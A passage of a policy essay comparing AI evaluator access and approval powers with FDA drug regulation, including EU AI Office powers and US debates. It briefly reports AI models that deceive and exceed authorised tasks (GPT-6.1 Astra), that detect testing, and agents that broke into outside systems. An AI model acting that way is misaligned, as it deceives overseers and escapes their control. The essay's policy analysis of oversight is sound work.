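With that much money from elsewhere, METR could afford to lose any one developer's fee, but it couldn't as easily replace the access. If Anthropic excluded METR, no other company could supply Anthropic's training data, and a large part of METR's work would become impossible. So an evaluator with no paying clients can still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with a developer.

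Drug regulators take money from the companies they review. In fiscal year 2026, a sponsor paid the FDA about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. Critics have long worried that such fees make the agency too eager to please the industry. But the agency sets the fee under federal law, and the sponsor owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. A dissatisfied sponsor also can't choose another American regulator. Similar terms might suit AI evaluators, if someone other than the developer assigned the work.

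### Government agreements

Much less is known about the agreements between developers and the government institutes. In August 2024 the US institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. That November it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint assessment, *Pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The assessment shows that the institutes tested at least one model before release and could publish something about it. It is unclear what the developers could have removed from it, or whether the institutes could have disclosed any removals.

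Secrecy lets a government institute use the classified information it may need to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The institute can't publish such a test in full, but it could still publish the terms of its agreements, because knowing who controls redactions would not help anyone build a weapon.

### The same terms at a drug regulator

The AI column below takes the strongest terms on each point from any of the agreements, so no single evaluator has all of them.

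| | Strongest AI terms of 2026 | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Material seen | Internal tools, checkpoints, training records and staff | Data on every patient, protocols, manufacturing details and, on inspection, a clinic's own records |
| Who decides the scope | The developer and evaluator, by contract | The agency, under federal law |
| Timing | During training and internal use | Before the first human dose, during trials, before sale and after it |
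| Length | Ongoing, while the developer agrees | As long as the drug is in trials or on sale |
| Staff | Six per evaluator | A review team of doctors, statisticians and other specialists, plus inspectors |
| Payment | No fee from the developer | Fees set under federal law, and public money |
| Right to publish | The evaluator's own report, without a veto | The agency's own review, usually only after approval |
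| Who decides on redactions | The developer | The agency, under disclosure law |
| Disclosure of redactions | The evaluator can describe their effect | The published review marks each gap and gives its legal ground |

AI evaluators have better terms than FDA reviewers in some respects. Apollo can examine a model during training and ask staff about decisions they made that week. FDA reviewers work mainly from what a sponsor submits, and the agency's inspectors visit only a small share of trial sites. METR can also publish criticism of a product early, while the FDA's review normally stays private until the agency has approved the drug.

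The FDA's main advantage is that it doesn't need the sponsor's agreement for any of this. It also decides what its published reviews leave out, so a sponsor can't remove the evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion by calling it confidential. Developers could voluntarily adopt part of this arrangement. Anthropic, for instance, could let a retired judge or another outsider rule on each disputed redaction in METR's next report, and the evidence would stay private while they decided.

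## The power to refuse approval

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a sponsor that withholds data usually has to give up the American market. In most of the world, an AI developer can release a model without anyone's permission. Geoffrey Hinton and others want to change that, and several governments gained or discussed new powers over AI in 2026. But drug approval has been expensive and has sometimes failed.

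### What makes a sponsor comply

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which it defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA can keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous or useless.

Suppose FDA reviewers notice a few cases of liver damage in a phase 3 trial and ask for another trial, which would cost $80 million. The sponsor may think the cases were a coincidence. But if it expects the drug to bring in $500 million a year, it will probably run the trial, because otherwise it may never sell the drug.

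Fines alone have worked less well, as sponsors' poor compliance with the law on posting trial results shows.

If a company refuses or delays an FDA inspection of its factory, the law treats its drug as adulterated, which makes it illegal to sell. The government can seize unapproved drugs, ask a court to stop their sale or prosecute the seller. Under a 1975 Supreme Court decision, courts can convict a senior executive who had the authority to prevent a violation, even if the executive didn't know about it.

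The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's strength comes from its control over market entry, and that the agency is much weaker once a drug is on sale. For example, the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on limited evidence in 2011. In 2019, a larger trial found no benefit, but the agency did not manage to withdraw the approval until 2023.

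### The cost of proof

Estimates of the cost of developing one approved drug run from about $300 million to $2.8 billion. In 2016 Joseph DiMasi and two colleagues put the average at $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten companies. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and two colleagues found a median of about $1 billion, using public data on 63 drugs. A 2025 study from the research organisation RAND put the median at $708 million.

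The estimates differ partly because they cover different drugs and companies. They also depend on how researchers count failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. At the 10.5% annual rate that DiMasi's team used, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million. Only about $1.4 billion of the team's $2.6 billion estimate was money that companies had spent.

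In the same study, drugs took an average of about eight years from the first human trial to approval. The FDA's review is a small part of that. The agency aims to decide within ten months on most applications and six on urgent ones, after an initial check that usually takes two months. Sponsors would also run some trials even if the law didn't require them, because doctors and insurers want evidence too.

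Approval rules can also stop companies from developing a drug. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that about 40 new drugs a year had reached the US market before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year after it. The decline had begun before the law passed, so the law was probably not the only cause, and some of the missing drugs might have been useless. Still, patients who never get a useful drug are much harder to count than patients harmed by a bad one.

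Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to speed up reviews, and these fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. The AI Now Institute warns that this gives the companies leverage, because the agency must regularly submit its budgets to them. The fees also come with review deadlines. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by the pattern.

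### Aducanumab

The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The sponsor must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. This route brought HIV and cancer drugs to patients years earlier, but it can also let through a drug that improves the measure without helping patients.

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Later data changed the result of one trial, showing that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose did slightly worse than the placebo.

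The FDA's statistical reviewer thought the evidence for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was inadequate. In November 2020 the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether it could treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. FDA officials told the advisers that they were not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, but the agency did so when it granted accelerated approval in June 2021. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

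Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. About 40% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds, mostly without symptoms, compared with about 10% on placebo. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Congressional investigators later called the FDA's dealings with Biogen "rife with irregularities". Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024, before finishing the confirmatory trial.

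The idea behind aducanumab had some basis, since lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. But the FDA had approved aducanumab before anyone could know whether it helped. Medicare's refusal to pay limited the damage, which fits the AI Now Institute's point that doctors and insurers provide a second check when a regulator is too lenient.

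### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually read the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept a single trial with supporting evidence, and it did so in many cases. In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that a single trial with supporting evidence would become the default.

Suppose 100 drugs reach phase 3, and 60 of them work. A trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look beneficial. If the FDA requires one successful trial, about 54 useful drugs and one useless drug pass. If it requires two, about 49 useful drugs pass and almost no useless ones. The second trial keeps out one useless drug but also about five useful ones, and adds time and expense. This calculation assumes well-run trials, but a second trial also protects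 against faults that statistics can't measure, such as a dishonest investigator.

The agency loosened other requirements too. In 2025 it proposed a route to approval for treatments tailored to patients with very rare diseases, when an ordinary trial isn't possible and there is a plausible reason to expect the treatment to work. It also began offering some companies decisions within one or two months. In November 2026, however, Liu reported that the FDA appeared to have paused its fast review programme.

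### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, require safeguards, and have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer up to that amount just for refusing to provide information or access to a model.

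Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's access can include a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's employees can use. It can also make a developer turn off logs that would record the Commission's tests, which most outside evaluators can't do.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research may therefore find it harder to get appointed, because they gained their experience through agreements with developers.

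In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the law and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This comes closest to the FDA's power to refuse approval, but the Commission has to justify blocking a model, and the developer can release it if the Commission does nothing.

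The EU AI Office may also lack the staff to use these powers often. Forty of its staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The European Commission says the office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

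### Does EU law reach testing?

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, and the summer's break-ins raised questions about how far that exemption extends. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and in October it sent both companies formal requests for information.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts two positions reported by Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the Commission could act on the OpenAI incident.

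The Act may also cover internal deployment, because putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the exemption may therefore end when employees start using a system, unless they use it only for scientific research. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, treats the matter as unsettled. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, September 2026) likewise argues that the Act may apply to models that a developer never releases.

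The code of practice also calls for developers to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission could therefore examine how a developer tested a model that later went on sale, even if it couldn't have stopped the test. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. They expected formal investigations to open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

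### The United States and China

The United States has no federal approval system for AI models. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government early access (The News International, *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases*, 2026). The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House planned to exempt cheaper "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

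Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month, though, the government was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed such a body on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would do so voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* welcomes the general idea but warns that industry funding could create the same conflict of interest as when companies pay for their own credit ratings.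 It recommends funding standard-setting with money from outside the industry.

Two bills in Congress would go further. One, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 and would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to a *Reason* magazine report that November. Neither has become law, and the California and New York laws on incident reporting don't require approval before release.

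China comes closer to requiring approval. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice test models before launch. These checks focus heavily on political content, so they offer little guidance on testing whether an AI system might escape human control.

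### GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest recent case of a model failing its safety tests, the developer itself decided not to release it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

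OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1, a planned product, over a safety problem, which shows that a developer can refuse to release its own model despite commercial reasons to do so. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided what would count as a repair, and it could have released GPT-6.1 without approval from any American regulator. A developer with less money or a stronger competitor might have done so.

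### The argument over drug-style approval

Hinton's proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the same, with an approval gate for general-purpose models, compulsory outside audits and a second gate for some high-risk uses. It also recommends that developers notify the regulator of large training runs, so that the regulator learns of a model before it is ready for sale.

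The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects a new agency for AI, but it makes a useful argument for approval. Much of what we know about how drugs work comes from evidence the FDA required before companies could enter the market. AI companies have less reason to study their products' faults if publishing the results could only hurt sales. The institute also wants evidence of benefit, since a regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing how much people would benefit.

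Critics reply that nobody agrees on how to measure the safety or benefit of a general-purpose model. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that models outgrow benchmarks and change after testing. A regulator would have to use test scores as an indirect measure, much as the FDA used amyloid, and models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Supporters can answer that drug regulation also started with poor methods. After 1962 the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products already on sale and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. But if a regulator starts with weak tests, its approval could lead people to trust a dangerous model.

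The number of possible uses is a harder problem. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review fits particular applications best, such as an AI system for diagnosing cancer, and doubts that a regulator could list every possible harm from the underlying model in advance. One answer is to use the Ada Lovelace Institute's two gates. At the first, evaluators could check for dangers common to many uses, such as help with building weapons or attempts to evade control. At the second, existing agencies could judge each high-risk use. This would leave many ordinary harms to the second gate, but evaluators have at least begun to learn how to do the checks at the first.

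Delay could harm people who would benefit from a model, including security staff who need it to find flaws before attackers do. It could also favour countries with looser rules. In an essay that the AI Now Institute quotes, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". A delay of weeks would do far less harm than the eight years that drug trials take, and a regulator could give defenders early access. But a short review would miss more, as evaluators given only a few days have found.

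Both institutes accept that compliance costs can favour large companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked US senators in 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable systems, and critics suspected licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements and support for smaller companies. A threshold based on capability would exempt most of them from the full review, though not a small company that built a dangerous model.

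The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would focus on defences where the harm would occur, such as email filters, computer security and controls on dangerous biological materials. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that these work better than safeguards in the model, which often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones because the same email could be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. They also argue that restricting who can build powerful AI concentrates power and leaves society less prepared when the restrictions fail. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

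Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents itself, which supports the case for strong defences. But at least two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed, and they could hardly have prepared for a test they had never heard of. Resilience also offers less protection against harms too large to recover from. Governments can invest in better defences and still examine the most dangerous models before release.

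### Access without approval

A law could require access without requiring approval, although much of this argument treats them as one policy. An access rule and an approval rule have different effects if an examiner takes no action.

| Rule | If the examiner takes no action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access on demand | The product can go on sale | EU powers over general-purpose AI |
| Notice and a waiting period | The product can go on sale when the period ends | US drug sales from 1938 to 1962 |
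| Approval | The product stays off the market | US drug sales since 1962 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closer to the first rule than the third, because it would make testing compulsory but would not require the government to approve the result. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Like the bill, this proposal would give the government information without requiring it to approve anything.

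Compulsory access avoids many objections to approval. It requires no agreed definition of a safe model, and it can run alongside training without delaying a release. It would also produce some of the evidence needed to set a standard later. Buyers could act on the findings before any regulator did. Banks might treat the voluntary US tests as a seal of inspection, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), much as insurers and doctors add their own checks to the FDA's.

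But an examiner who discovers an urgent danger also needs someone with the power to act on it. The EU's emergency measures could give the Commission that power without making every developer wait for approval, much as a clinical hold lets the FDA stop a trial it had allowed to start. The measures would work only if the Commission learned of the danger before release and the courts agreed that the AI Act applied.
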